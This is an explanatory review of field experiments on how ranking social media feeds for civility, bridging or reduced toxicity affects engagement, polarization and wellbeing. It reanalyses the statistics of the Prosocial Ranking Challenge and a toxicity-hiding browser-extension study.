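A non-significant result is one that chance could plausibly have produced if the true effect were zero, but often chance could also have produced it if the true effect were large. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) complain in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* that misuse of significance tests and confidence intervals remains "rampant" despite decades of criticism.

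A confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of effects that fit the data. These invented results again assume a ratio of 2 and no baseline data:

| Users per arm | Measured change in time | 95% confidence interval | Significant? | Rules out a loss above 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | −3% | −26% to +20% | No | No |
| 5,000,000 | −0.1% | −0.35% to +0.15% | No | Yes |
| 5,000,000 | −0.3% | −0.55% to −0.05% | Yes | Yes |

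The first two results are both "not significant", but only the second is evidence that the change reduced engagement little, if at all. The third shows a definite loss of engagement that a platform might accept. Najmi makes the same point with a medical study widely taken to show that happiness does not affect mortality. Its confidence interval for deaths from all causes ran from −6% to +1%. An online service would consider an interval several percentage points wide too imprecise to show that a change had no meaningful effect.

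An equivalence test formalizes this reasoning. The researcher first chooses a margin, such as 1%, and assumes that the true effect is at least that large unless the data provide enough evidence against it. A noisy experiment fails this test, but it can easily "pass" an ordinary one by finding no significant effect. When only losses matter, a one-sided version called a non-inferiority test is enough.

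*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify uses non-inferiority tests for what it calls guardrail metrics. In one example, a team trying to increase time spent on music has to show that podcast listening has not fallen by more than a set margin. Spotify also runs a separate test of whether each guardrail metric has deteriorated.

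If a societal signal does not affect engagement, a platform needs about 500,000 users per arm for an 80% chance of ruling out a loss above 1%, assuming that the standard deviation of engagement is twice its mean. Adjusting for baseline data that have a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome reduces this to about 180,000. With 600 users per arm and no baseline data, the smallest loss a study has the same chance of ruling out is about 29%. How small a loss a test should be able to rule out is a matter of judgment, since a platform might accept a 1% loss for a large fall in harassment but not for a barely measurable one.

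### Which metric, and how many

In platforms' own tests, the same change can move engagement metrics by very different amounts, or in opposite directions. *Deep Cross-Division Network for Product-and-Ratio Feature Interactions in Industrial Ranking* (2026) describes a two-week test in which one change raised shares by 16%, likes by 3.3% and viewing time by 0.33%, while impressions (the number of items shown) fell by 0.24%. Measured by impressions alone, the change would be reported as a loss. *Denoising Neural Reranker for Recommender Systems* (2025) reports a 1.1% rise in the number of videos watched and a slight fall in watch time.

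Time per user can also rise without an increase in the number of users. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test at Pinterest with about 12 million users per group. Total time spent rose by 0.39%, but the number of people spending time there hardly changed.

Retention usually changes much less than time spent in the app. In a week-long test on about 20 million of Kuaishou's daily users, *SWIM* (2026) found a 0.35% increase in time spent and a 0.048% increase in seven-day retention (confidence interval 0.01% to 0.09%). An experiment with a few thousand volunteers has almost no chance of detecting a change that small.

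Changes in rare actions are harder to detect because the standard deviation is large relative to the mean. Najmi calculates that if 5% of visits to a news site lead to a comment, the ratio of standard deviation to mean is about 4.4. Detecting a given percentage change then takes nearly five times as many observations as with a ratio of 2.

The benefits of a societal signal can be harder to detect than its costs. According to Cunningham and colleagues, two platforms surveyed users about their overall satisfaction, and workshop participants agreed that most ranking changes had too small an effect on such measures to detect reliably. An internal Facebook document called measures of sentiment "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions." A launch test can therefore show a clear loss of clicks and no visible gain, even when users are better off.

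Testing many metrics increases the chance of a false positive. If a change has no effect, ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result. Researchers can guard against this by naming their main outcomes in advance, as Stray and colleagues did for ten outcomes, or by requiring stronger evidence from each test. Dividing the 5% threshold by ten makes claims of benefit more trustworthy, but it raises the smallest effect the test can detect by about 30%, so a loss of engagement is easier to miss.

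When a change must pass every guardrail, the danger is rejecting a harmless one. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five. Schultzberg and colleagues show that the significance threshold then needs no correction, but each test needs more power, and therefore more users.

### Percentages, minutes and standard deviations

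The same loss can look trivial or serious depending on whether it is reported in minutes or as a percentage, and on the baseline used for the percentage. A loss of 0.3 minutes a day is 5.5% of the 5.5 minutes that Stray and colleagues' participants averaged on Facebook over the experiment, but 2.7% of the 11 minutes that the Facebook users among them averaged at the start. On Kuaishou, where people average more than two hours a day, it would be less than 0.25%.

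A browser extension measures only time on a computer, so the percentage loss it reports is a percentage of that time. If someone spends 10 minutes a day on Facebook on a laptop and 20 on a phone, losing 0.3 minutes on the laptop is a 3% loss of laptop time but a 1% loss of total time. If the platform adopted the ranker, its loss could be larger than 1%, because the ranker would change the phone feed too.

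Academic papers often report effects in standard deviations, which can make a loss of engagement look much smaller than it is. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small. If the standard deviation of active time is twice its mean, a fall of that size is a 40% loss, and a fall of 0.05 standard deviations is a 10% loss.

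## What does it cost to rank civil and bridging posts higher?

In the largest field experiment on this question, people whose feeds favored civil and bridging posts spent about 2% less time on Facebook, X and Reddit combined. The true loss could be zero or several times that. Time spent fell on Facebook and Reddit but rose on X.

Stray and colleagues ran the experiment, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, through a browser extension from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 participants to the control group or to one of five rankers, each of which changed a participant's feeds on all three platforms at once.

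Three of the five rankers came from a public competition, which drew 21 entries and produced eight finalists, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge announcement. The researchers chose the other two themselves, with part of the funding from Jigsaw, the Google unit whose classifiers those two rankers use. When they opened the competition, Stray and colleagues estimated that recruiting and paying enough participants would cost about $50,000 per ranker.

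### The five rankers

The simplest ranker, Uprank Bridging, sorts posts and comments by their average score on six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. The scores come from Perspective, Jigsaw's comment-rating service.

Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic starts from the same average and subtracts two penalties:

score = bridging − ½ persuasion − ½ toxicity

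"Persuasion" here covers manipulative appeals such as fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage. "Toxicity" covers insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity. Suppose a heartfelt but furious post scores 0.7 for bridging, 0.6 for persuasion and 0.4 for toxicity. The first ranker gives it 0.7. The second subtracts half of the persuasion and toxicity scores, which leaves 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.2. A duller post with scores of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 gets 0.3 from the second ranker, so it ranks above the furious one.

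These two rankers only reorder posts, but they moved the average post by about 30% of the length of its batch, or 15 places in a batch of 50. Neither ranker gives any weight to engagement, which amounts to an extremely large λ. The loss of engagement is limited because the platform had already picked the batch, largely for predicted engagement, so someone who scrolls to the end still sees the same posts. A platform that added the same scores to its own formula with a small weight should lose less engagement.

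The other three rankers bring in posts from outside the feed. Diverse Approval replaces every post about political or social issues with another on such issues that should appeal to both parties. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rates how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each candidate post, and both ratings must be at least 3 out of 5. Community Notes also relies on approval from both sides, but here a language model estimates that approval. The team did not systematically check the estimates against real people's opinions.

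Challenging Stereotypes replaces the most political fifth of the feed with posts that contradict political stereotypes, such as one about Texas producing more solar energy than California. GPT-4o selects the replacements from about 650 sources and screens out outrage bait, conspiracy theories and strongly partisan posts.

Add News inserts stories that match the topics in the user's feed, taken from 95 reliable outlets. A quarter of the stories come from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. Inserted stories make up at most 15% of a user's daily posts, and the ranker doesn't remove any posts.

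The two Perspective rankers started on 6 September. Software delays held up the other three until 5 or 6 October on X and Reddit, and until 21 October on Facebook.

### Time on each platform

The table gives each ranker's effect on active time in minutes per day, with the percentage change in brackets. A dagger marks effects that Stray and colleagues report as significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Facebook | X | Reddit | Combined |
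|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 5.5 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.30 (−6%) | +0.15 (+5%) | −0.19 (−11%) | −0.26 (−3.0%) |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.37† (−7%) | +0.48† (+16%) | −0.22† (−12%) | −0.06 (−0.7%) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.46† (−8%) | +0.36† (+12%) | −0.14 (−8%) | +0.06 (+0.8%) |
| Add News | −0.38† (−7%) | +0.19 (+6%) | −0.04 (−2%) | −0.03 (−0.4%) |
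| Diverse Approval | +0.06 (+1%) | −0.51† (−17%) | +0.01 (+1%) | −0.30† (−3.6%) |

Stray and colleagues report that, for all five rankers together, daily time fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook (about 7%) and 0.20 minutes on Reddit (11%), but rose by 0.32 minutes on X (11%). Combined time fell by 0.19 minutes, or 2.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7% to +0.3%.

The team says in the project's newsletter, Ranking Challenge, that it does not know why X differs from the other two. Stray and colleagues take the result as evidence that some platforms could serve society better without losing business. That is plausible, since X's ranking formula gives a lot of weight to replies and may not maximize the time users spend on the platform.

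Diverse Approval is hard to fit into that explanation. It lowered time on X by 17%, while Challenging Stereotypes raised it by 12%, although both replace political posts with other political posts and draw on some of the same sources. Small differences in design may matter a great deal. For example, Diverse Approval replaces all political posts, while Challenging Stereotypes replaces only the most political fifth of the feed. Or the estimates may be much noisier than they look.

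### The average covers two rankers, not five

The published averages for time are almost exactly the results for the two Perspective rankers alone:

| Minutes per day | Facebook | X | Reddit | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published as the average of all five | −0.368 | +0.319 | −0.195 | −0.186 |
| The two Perspective rankers only | −0.369 | +0.319 | −0.195 | −0.186 |
| Simple average of the five | −0.288 | +0.133 | −0.116 | −0.118 |

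The same match appears in the results for likes, shares and other actions. Neither Stray and colleagues nor Ranking Challenge comments on it, but the regression equation suggests a cause. The regression compares people on the same calendar date who are the same number of days past the start of their treatment. Control users have no real start date, so the researchers gave them a nominal one, which for most is 6 September, when the first rankers began.

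On 1 November, a typical control user and a user of a Perspective ranker are both 56 days in, so the regression can compare them. A user whose ranker started on 5 October is only 27 days in, and hardly any control users are at that point. The three later rankers therefore barely affect the average, because there are almost no control users to compare them with. The results for individual rankers avoid this problem because the researchers matched the control group's start date to each ranker's.

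The 11% gain on X comes from two rankers that reorder posts by civility. Averaged over all five rankers, the gain on X is about 4.5%, the loss on Facebook is about 5%, and combined time falls by about 1.4%.

The combined time figures don't equal the sum of the platform figures. The averages for the three platforms add up to about 10.2 minutes a day, but the combined average is 8.5. For Challenging Stereotypes, the platform effects add up to a loss of 0.25 minutes, but the combined effect is a gain of 0.06. Counts of likes and other actions do add up, so whatever causes the mismatch affects only time. Summing the platform effects gives a 2.3% loss of time for the two Perspective rankers and a 2.7% loss for the average of all five.

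The researchers had named total time as a main outcome in advance. Their registration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), defines it as active time "summed across all three treated platforms". The registration's field for the smallest effect the study could detect is blank.

### How certain are the losses?

The published margins of error are probably too narrow. For time on Facebook, the standard error is 0.085 minutes for Diverse Approval and 0.173 for Uprank Bridging. Ordinary sampling error would be nearly the same for both, because the two groups differ in size by less than 10% and their members' time varies about equally.

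Stray and colleagues used a type of standard error designed for long runs of daily data, which they say increases statistical power. This method estimates noise largely from how the results fluctuate from day to day. If a few heavy users happen to change their habits permanently, the results for every later day shift by about the same amount, so the method may miss much of that uncertainty.

If the correlation is 0.8, as assumed earlier, the usual formula gives standard errors roughly two to three times as large for the two Perspective rankers. None of the three platform effects would then be significant. If the standard error for the effect on combined time only doubled, the interval for that effect would run from about −7% to +3%.

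The gain in time on X came from people who already used it regularly. In one check, Stray and colleagues excluded everyone who had used X for more than five minutes per week before the experiment. Among the remaining users, time on X did not rise, and combined time fell by 0.43 minutes a day. That would be a 5% loss if they averaged the same 8.5 minutes a day as the full sample.

In a stricter check, they dropped everyone who had used X in those weeks. The loss on Facebook fell from 0.37 minutes to 0.02. One explanation is that people who used both sites found X more appealing and moved some of their time there. In that case, Facebook lost time partly because X's feed changed, and a platform that adopted one of these rankers alone would see a different result. But the groups already differed at the start, so the pattern could also be chance drift.

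The captions for these checks probably mislabel the effects as minutes per day "per baseline hour". Read literally, that would make a loss of 0.37 about 0.6% instead of 7%. But when the researchers loosened the entry rule to include people who kept the extension for only two days, the loss on Facebook was 0.375, almost identical to the main result, which is in plain minutes per day.

Differences by party and sex were larger than the average effect. Combined time hardly changed among Democrats but fell by 0.69 minutes a day, around 8%, among everyone else. It rose by 0.32 minutes among men and fell by 0.73 among other participants. Only the difference by sex is significant at the 5% level, and the doubts about the standard errors apply here too. A platform would still want to know whether a ranker meant to bring the parties together was causing supporters of one party to spend less time there.

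### What the lost time bought

Affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other, fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The index combines ratings on a 100-point "feeling thermometer" with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap fell by about 1.5 points from an average of 40, just short of statistical significance. Stray and colleagues compare this drop with the gap's growth in the United States, about 0.6 points a year over the past four decades. By that measure, it would reverse about two and a half years of growth.

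The survey results average all five rankers, unlike the results for time. All five estimates point toward less polarization, but only those for Add News (−0.044 standard deviations) and Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic (−0.042) are significant. The abstract reports a benefit measured across five rankers alongside an engagement loss measured across two. For the two Perspective rankers alone, polarization fell by 0.029 standard deviations, which is not significant at the 5% level.

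Users' experience of the platforms became slightly worse, with a four-question index falling by 0.038 standard deviations. The index covered whether, in the past two weeks, people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected negatively by something, or seen content they considered bad for the world. Most of the fall came from Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). Stray and colleagues suggest that people can find negative news and posts that contradict their assumptions unpleasant, and that Challenging Stereotypes may have displaced posts that people valued. Ranking Challenge adds that the rankers had no real cycle of user testing, so a more polished version might do better.

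Wellbeing did not change. The estimated effect is −0.003 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.04 to +0.03, which rules out all but very small average effects. Empathy for the other party and support for partisan violence did not change significantly, nor did knowledge of the news, even among people whose ranker added news. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

The rankers that reduced polarization more did not appear to lose more time. Diverse Approval and Uprank Bridging lost the most combined time and reduced polarization the least, while Add News reduced it the most and lost almost no time. The estimates are noisy, so the order could easily be different in another experiment. For the same reason, the number of minutes lost per unit of reduced polarization would be an unreliable measure of the tradeoff.

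### Was engagement sacrificed?

The best support for the claim in the paper's subtitle, *Reducing Polarization on Social Media without Sacrificing Engagement*, is the count of likes, shares and other actions. Stray and colleagues used this count because a software fault had spoiled their planned measure, actions per post seen. People took 0.13 more actions a day under the two Perspective rankers, a rise of 2%, with an interval from about −2% to +6%. The simple average across the five rankers was a rise of just under 1%.

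The subtitle is too strong a claim about time spent. Combined time probably fell, and although the fall is not statistically significant, the interval includes losses several times larger than the changes platforms usually act on. Facebook and Reddit would each have lost time under most of the rankers, and a gain at X would not offset either company's loss. The body of the paper more carefully describes the effects on engagement as "small and sometimes positive" and the overall result as a complex trade-off.

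The registration also lists a measure of retention, the share of people still visiting each platform in the fifth month compared with the first. Stray and colleagues have not yet reported it. Some of the team are now working on GreenEarth, an open-source recommender for Bluesky and related apps that will let people choose feeds of this kind.

### Moving hostile posts down on X

A platform can also demote only the most hostile posts. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested this on X in the summer of 2024. A language model flagged political posts that showed at least four of eight kinds of hostility toward democracy or the other party, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisan cooperation. These made up about a tenth of the posts people saw before the experiment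 changed their feeds.

The experiment lasted ten days, with normal ranking for the first three, and 1,256 people completed it. In one part of the study, with 727 people, the extension moved flagged posts far down the treatment group's feeds, and that group saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other part, with 529 people, the extension inserted flagged posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%.

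People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 points cooler. Those who saw fewer also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

None of the differences in engagement was statistically significant:

| | Fewer hostile posts: control | Fewer hostile posts: treated | More hostile posts: control | More hostile posts: treated |
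|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions per day | 1.53 | 1.49 | 1.65 | 1.53 |
| Share of posts reposted | 0.74% | 0.46% | 0.52% | 1.07% |
| Share of posts liked | 4.96% | 4.15% | 4.48% | 5.46% |

Piccardi and colleagues accept that a larger study might find an effect. They say their data suggest it would be small, but the table does not support that. People shown fewer hostile posts had a repost rate 38% lower than the control group's and a like rate 16% lower. Both rates rose when hostile posts were added, as one would expect if hostility attracts engagement. With about 360 people in each group, the study was too small to distinguish such differences from chance.

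The final version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, appeared in *Science* in November 2025. According to ScienceBlog, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and viewed and liked fewer posts, but engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see. The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also describes a slight fall in engagement, with less time spent and fewer likes.

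These accounts give the direction of the loss but not a percentage. They also reverse the preprint's finding that engagement rates were lower in the treated group. Adjusting for earlier habits may explain the reversal, since the published data include each person's engagement during the first three days. If the later result is right, counting likes per post would make the ranker look beneficial even though users spent less time on the platform and gave fewer likes in total.

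Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News (*New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*) that they "didn't remove anything", although The Decoder describes the hostile posts as removed. People who scrolled far enough would still reach the demoted posts. The study therefore measured how demoting the posts affected engagement, and deleting them might reduce engagement more.

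### Evidence from simulated feeds

The method came from an earlier lab study, *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023). In its first experiment, 1,380 American partisans read a fixed political feed. Moving hostile posts down or removing them reduced animosity toward the other party without a detectable loss of engagement. This result, like others from simulated feeds, is weak evidence about the effect on engagement. The study's main contribution was showing that a language model could score the posts. Piccardi and colleagues report that the model agrees with trained human raters about as well as the raters agree with one another.

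The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes a newer experiment that compared engagement-based ranking with two alternatives. A bridging feed brought liberals and conservatives closer together in some cases, and a feed designed to improve collective judgment made participants' factual judgments more accurate. These findings add to the evidence that such rankers have benefits, but they do not show what a platform would lose by using them.

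### Less hostility or less politics?

In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts on X got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If this is generally true, demoting hostile political posts reduces engagement largely because people see less politics. A ranker could then avoid part of the loss by replacing those posts with civil political ones.

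Two of the rankers that Stray and colleagues tested did something close to this, and they had opposite effects on time spent on X. Challenging Stereotypes, which replaced the most political posts with less predictable ones, raised it, while Diverse Approval, which replaced political posts with ones meant to please both parties, lowered it. Keeping the amount of politics constant is evidently not enough to keep people on the site. The replacements may also need to be interesting, and a language model's guess that both parties would like a post does not reliably show that it is.

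## What does it cost to hide toxic posts?

Platforms often remove hostile posts instead of ranking them lower. In the main field experiment on removal, people whose browsers hid toxic posts and comments scrolled through 23% less material and saw 27% fewer ads on Facebook than they otherwise would have. They also spent 9% less time on Facebook, though this estimate is less certain. Their time on Twitter hardly changed.

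Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran this experiment in the summer of 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought Twitter, and described it in a January 2025 paper. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads aimed at American adults using computers. They advertised a better social media experience and didn't mention toxicity, so people had no reason to join based on how they felt about it.

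### What the extension hid

The browser extension sent the text of every post, comment and reply to a classifier called Detoxify, which estimates what share of people would call it toxic. The extension hid everything that scored above 0.3, which corresponds to about three raters in ten. Swearing raises the score, but text without swearing can also score above 0.3. For example, "Women are not as smart as men" scores 0.63.

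When the extension hid a post, the next one moved up to fill the gap. Hiding a post also hid its comments, and hiding a comment also hid its replies. Hiding an item typically took 0.4 seconds. Sites load posts before the user reaches them, so the extension would have hidden many toxic items before the user saw them.

For the first two weeks, the extension only recorded what people did. It then began hiding toxic items, without notice, for the 391 people in the treatment group. Over the next six weeks it hid 6.6% of what the platforms sent them: 4.9% on Facebook, 7.2% on Twitter and 6.3% on YouTube, where it hid comments but not videos. What they saw was on average 73% less toxic than what the control group saw. The platforms' rankers did not adapt to the hiding and kept sending equally toxic material to both groups.

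### What people did less of

The table shows the daily effects, with each effect as a percentage of the average in brackets. A dagger marks effects that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report as significant at the 5% level.

| Per day | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time (minutes) | −1.3† (−9%) | −0.4 (−1%) | −0.6† (−7%) |
| Sessions | −0.5 (−12%) | −1.4† (−24%) | −0.9† (−22%) |
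| Posts and comments loaded, including hidden ones | −16.5† (−23%) | +0.2 (0%) | −1.9 (−5%) |
| Ads loaded | −2.3† (−27%) | −0.6 (−6%) | not measured |
| Clicks to open comments | −0.6† (−24%) | −0.6† (−13%) | not measured |
| Reactions and own posts | −0.5 (−10%) | +0.5 (+4%) | +0.2 (+36%) |

An index that combines these measures with ad clicks fell by 0.054 standard deviations across the three platforms. On Facebook, a similar fall of 0.063 standard deviations corresponded to users spending a tenth less time and seeing a quarter fewer ads. The researchers chose this index after registering the study, partly because they had not expected to be able to measure ads on Facebook. Their registered index, which covers only time, content and reactions or posts, fell by 0.032 standard deviations.

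The number of ads shown on Facebook fell about three times as much as the time people spent there. Facebook places ads between posts, so the number of ads depends on how far people scroll rather than how long they stay. A launch test that tracked only active time would have missed most of the drop in ads. The ad counts are somewhat rough because a language model identified the Facebook ads from their text. In a check of about 60 posts, it missed roughly one ad in ten.

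Using average ad prices for 2022, the researchers estimated the lost revenue at $440 across all users over the six weeks. At those prices, the missing ads were worth about 65 cents per Facebook user, out of roughly $2.40, and 4 cents per Twitter user, so the researchers seem to have calculated the $440 by applying the loss to everyone in the study, including the control group.

Most of the lost engagement came from the half of the sample that had seen more toxicity before the hiding began. The index fell by 0.094 standard deviations in that half, while the fall of 0.018 in the other half was not statistically significant. People who had seen more toxicity may like hostile posts, but hiding also removed more posts from their feeds, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

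People who saw less toxicity also wrote less of it. The average toxicity of their own posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. Part of the drop may have occurred because people couldn't reply to insults they didn't see. A survey at the end found no difference in how the two groups rated seven toxic statements, so there is no sign that people's standards had changed. If a whole platform hid toxic posts, its users would presumably write fewer of them, so there would be fewer to hide.

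### How solid are the losses?

The published margins of error are too narrow, because the researchers used the same type of standard error as Stray and colleagues. Here, though, the researchers also published a check that treats each person, not each day, as the independent unit. In that check, the standard error of the index tripled from 0.010 to 0.030, and the overall loss was significant only at the 10% level. Facebook's loss remained significant at the 5% level, but Twitter's and YouTube's did not.

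They give this check for the index but not for time or ads. If the errors for those grew as much as the error for the Facebook index did, by a factor of 2.7, the 95% confidence intervals on Facebook would be:

| Facebook | Estimate | Published errors | Errors 2.7 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time | −9% | −15% to −4% | −24% to +6% |
| Posts and comments loaded | −23% | −30% to −16% | −43% to −3% |
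| Ads loaded | −27% | −36% to −17% | −53% to 0% |

With the larger errors, the experiment would more often than not fail to detect a drop of less than about 15% in time spent on Facebook. The evidence that scrolling fell is therefore much stronger than the evidence that time spent fell.

The paper's history supports the same conclusion. A January 2023 draft by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, which covered 836 people, reported the same 23% drop in posts and comments on Facebook but no change in time spent on Facebook or Twitter. The drop in time spent appeared in a later version with a smaller sample. The abstract of the latest revision, from May 2026, lists losses of time, content and ads.

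### Where the time went

People in the treatment group spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other social media and messaging sites, a rise of 22%. All of the increase was on social media such as Reddit, not messaging apps. For someone who used all three filtered platforms, the estimated losses add up to 2.3 minutes a day, so the gain elsewhere offsets about four-fifths of them. On these figures, people cut their total use of social media only slightly. The 1.8-minute estimate has the same narrow standard errors as the others and would probably not be significant with wider ones.

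This matters for moderation because people might leave a filtered site for a more toxic one. Rizzi and Stalinski (2025) argue in *Toxic Content and Engagement* that regulation pushes users toward less regulated spaces. In this experiment, however, the extra time did not go to sites classified as more toxic, according to *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, a later paper by two of the same researchers and their colleagues (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza et al., 2026).

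### Was toxicity the cause?

If the loss in engagement came from a side effect of the extension, a platform could remove toxic posts without that loss, and the experiment would provide little evidence about whether hostility attracts people.

Perhaps removing any 7% of an optimized feed would reduce engagement. The researchers reply that Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut the amount of like-minded content on Facebook without reducing time spent. That shows that a feed can depart from its usual ranking without losing engagement, but it doesn't show that this particular departure had no effect. Larger departures can reduce engagement substantially. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment on an Indian video app resembling TikTok, in which replacing the personalized feed with random posts cut time spent by 35%.

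Theory supports the researchers better than the precedent does. In the earlier example with 50 candidate posts, deleting a random 5% lowers the engagement advantage of the post shown by less than 1%. Such a deletion alone is unlikely to cause losses as large as Facebook's.

The direct test would use a second control group that loses the same number of posts at random. The 2022 experiment had no such group. The mental health study had one, but its researchers collected no data on people's habits before the hiding began. They did not measure engagement because they judged that the study would be too imprecise without that data.

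The flicker of disappearing posts might also have annoyed people. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2026), in *Perception of browser extension*, registered a test in which people use Facebook for five minutes while the extension hides 5% of posts and comments at random, after either 0.4 or 1.3 seconds. The mental-health paper reports that neither the hiding nor the longer delay affected users' experience. This is mildly reassuring, but the planned sample could reliably detect only effects of about 0.18 standard deviations or more on people's ratings, and five minutes is too short for small irritations to change a habit.

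Another objection is that hiding posts shortens the feed, so people see less without choosing to. The researchers answer this well for scrolling on Facebook. They counted every item the platform loaded, including those the extension then hid, and that count still fell by 23%. The objection holds on YouTube, where items displayed fell by 11% but items loaded fell by only 5%, which is not significant, and the comments under a video eventually run out. The figures for time spent are not corrected for hidden items. If people read nothing in place of the 5% of Facebook items that were hidden, that could account for about half of the 9% drop in time spent.

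Hiding posts but not ads also brings the ads closer together. In a related experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2025) found in *Essays on Economics of Media* that heavier ad loads reduce engagement. But ads make up about 13% of what people see on Facebook, and hiding 5% of the rest raises that share by less than one percentage point.

Toxic posts are often about politics, so the extension might have removed a topic people enjoy. To check, the researchers had GPT-4o sort what people saw into 26 topics. The share of politics did not change. Only personal finance and film and television changed significantly, both by small amounts, and one or two such results out of 26 would be expected by chance. The extension therefore left the mix of broad topics largely unchanged, though it may have changed the mix of narrower ones.

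The evidence that participants did not switch to their phones is weaker. They did about 60% of their Twitter browsing and 56% of their Facebook browsing on a computer, so they could easily have moved to a phone, where the filter did not work. Data from Twitter show that the treatment group made 31% fewer posts and 61% fewer reposts on their phones, the opposite of what switching would produce. But these figures cover posting, not reading, and they exclude Facebook, where the losses were largest. They are also suspiciously large. The filter did not reduce reactions and posts on Twitter in the browser, so it is hard to see why it would more than halve reposts on phones. The mental-health study adds some evidence against switching, since its participants did not report moving from computers to phones.

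### Why clicks are a poor guide to welfare

Hostile posts can keep people on a site longer while making them worse off, so falling use doesn't always show that a change has harmed people, though economists often infer that it does. In the earlier example, someone dislikes toxic posts but reads the comments anyway. If seeing an insult reduces that person's enjoyment by 3 units and reading the replies adds back 1, they stay longer because the replies add some enjoyment, but they are still 2 units worse off over the whole visit.

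To test this, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited 4,120 American adults for a survey experiment. Participants bid for a job transcribing 100 social media posts, after typing out two practice posts. The lowest bidder would get the job at the second-lowest price, so people had no reason to misstate the pay they wanted. Everyone saw the same first post. The second was either toxic or a milder version of the same sentence:

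- Some people saw a statement of hatred for Black people, and others saw "I hate Mondays" in the same setting.
- Some people saw an obscene version of "You are a moron", and others saw "You are very misguided."

A link under the post opened its comments. Clicking it earned nothing and took time.

| Effect of the toxic version | Hateful post | Profane post |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on comments | +9.4 points | +2.8 points (not significant) |
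| Pay asked to transcribe 100 posts | +$0.62 | +$0.03 (not significant) |
| Entertainment rating, out of 100 | −11 | +5 |

Taking the hateful and profane posts together, toxicity raised clicks on comments by 6.1 percentage points, from a base of about a third. The hateful post attracted the most extra clicks, but people found it less entertaining and wanted about 5% more pay to read others like it. People found the profane post slightly more entertaining, and it did not change the pay they wanted. The extra clicks therefore came with a probable loss of welfare for the hateful post and no measurable change for the profane one.

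The evidence of a loss is weak. The difference in pay is not significant among people who answered every comprehension question correctly, or when the pilot study is excluded. Each kind of toxicity was also tested with only one pair of sentences, and "I hate Mondays" may be more amusing than most posts. The clicks are firmer evidence that hostility arouses curiosity. They also help answer the objection about optimized feeds, because the survey had no ranker to disrupt.

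Hiding toxic posts can reduce engagement without making people better off. In the mental-health study, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and found that symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding posts at random had no such effect. The researchers suspect that hostile posts keep people in touch with what their friends and political allies care about. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, but that estimate is based on only about 171 people.

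The study valued the harm at about $158 per person, over 200 times the ad revenue lost per person in the 2022 experiment. That figure depends on a chain of assumptions, and the result needs to be replicated. The analysis includes only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, though dropout did not differ between the groups. The 2022 experiment found no significant change in wellbeing, but only about half of its participants answered the final survey. The larger experiment by Stray and colleagues reordered and added posts, and wellbeing did not change.

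A filter can also change how people see the posts that remain. Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026) showed all participants the same posts from a fictional platform and offered half the participants a filter for toxic political content. The offer made people more satisfied with the platform, but those who accepted it rated the posts as more hostile than did similar people who weren't offered the filter. In a follow-up, people who saw only positive posts also gave higher hostility ratings than people who saw a mixture.

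### Hiding compared with reordering

Hiding removes a few posts entirely, while reordering can affect the whole feed but keeps every post available. The table compares the 2022 experiment with four of the rankers that Stray and colleagues tested, showing the percentage change in time spent on each platform.

| | Hiding toxic items | Reordering by civility (two rankers) | Replacing political posts (two rankers) |
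|---|---|---|---|
| Content affected | 6.6% of posts and comments | Every post in the batch | All political posts, or the most political fifth of the feed |
| What fills the gap | The next item in the feed | Other posts from the same batch | Posts chosen by a language model |
| Facebook | −9% | −6% and −7% | +1% and −8% |
| Twitter/X | −1% | +5% and +16% | −17% and +12% |
| Reddit | Not filtered | −11% and −12% | +1% and −8% |
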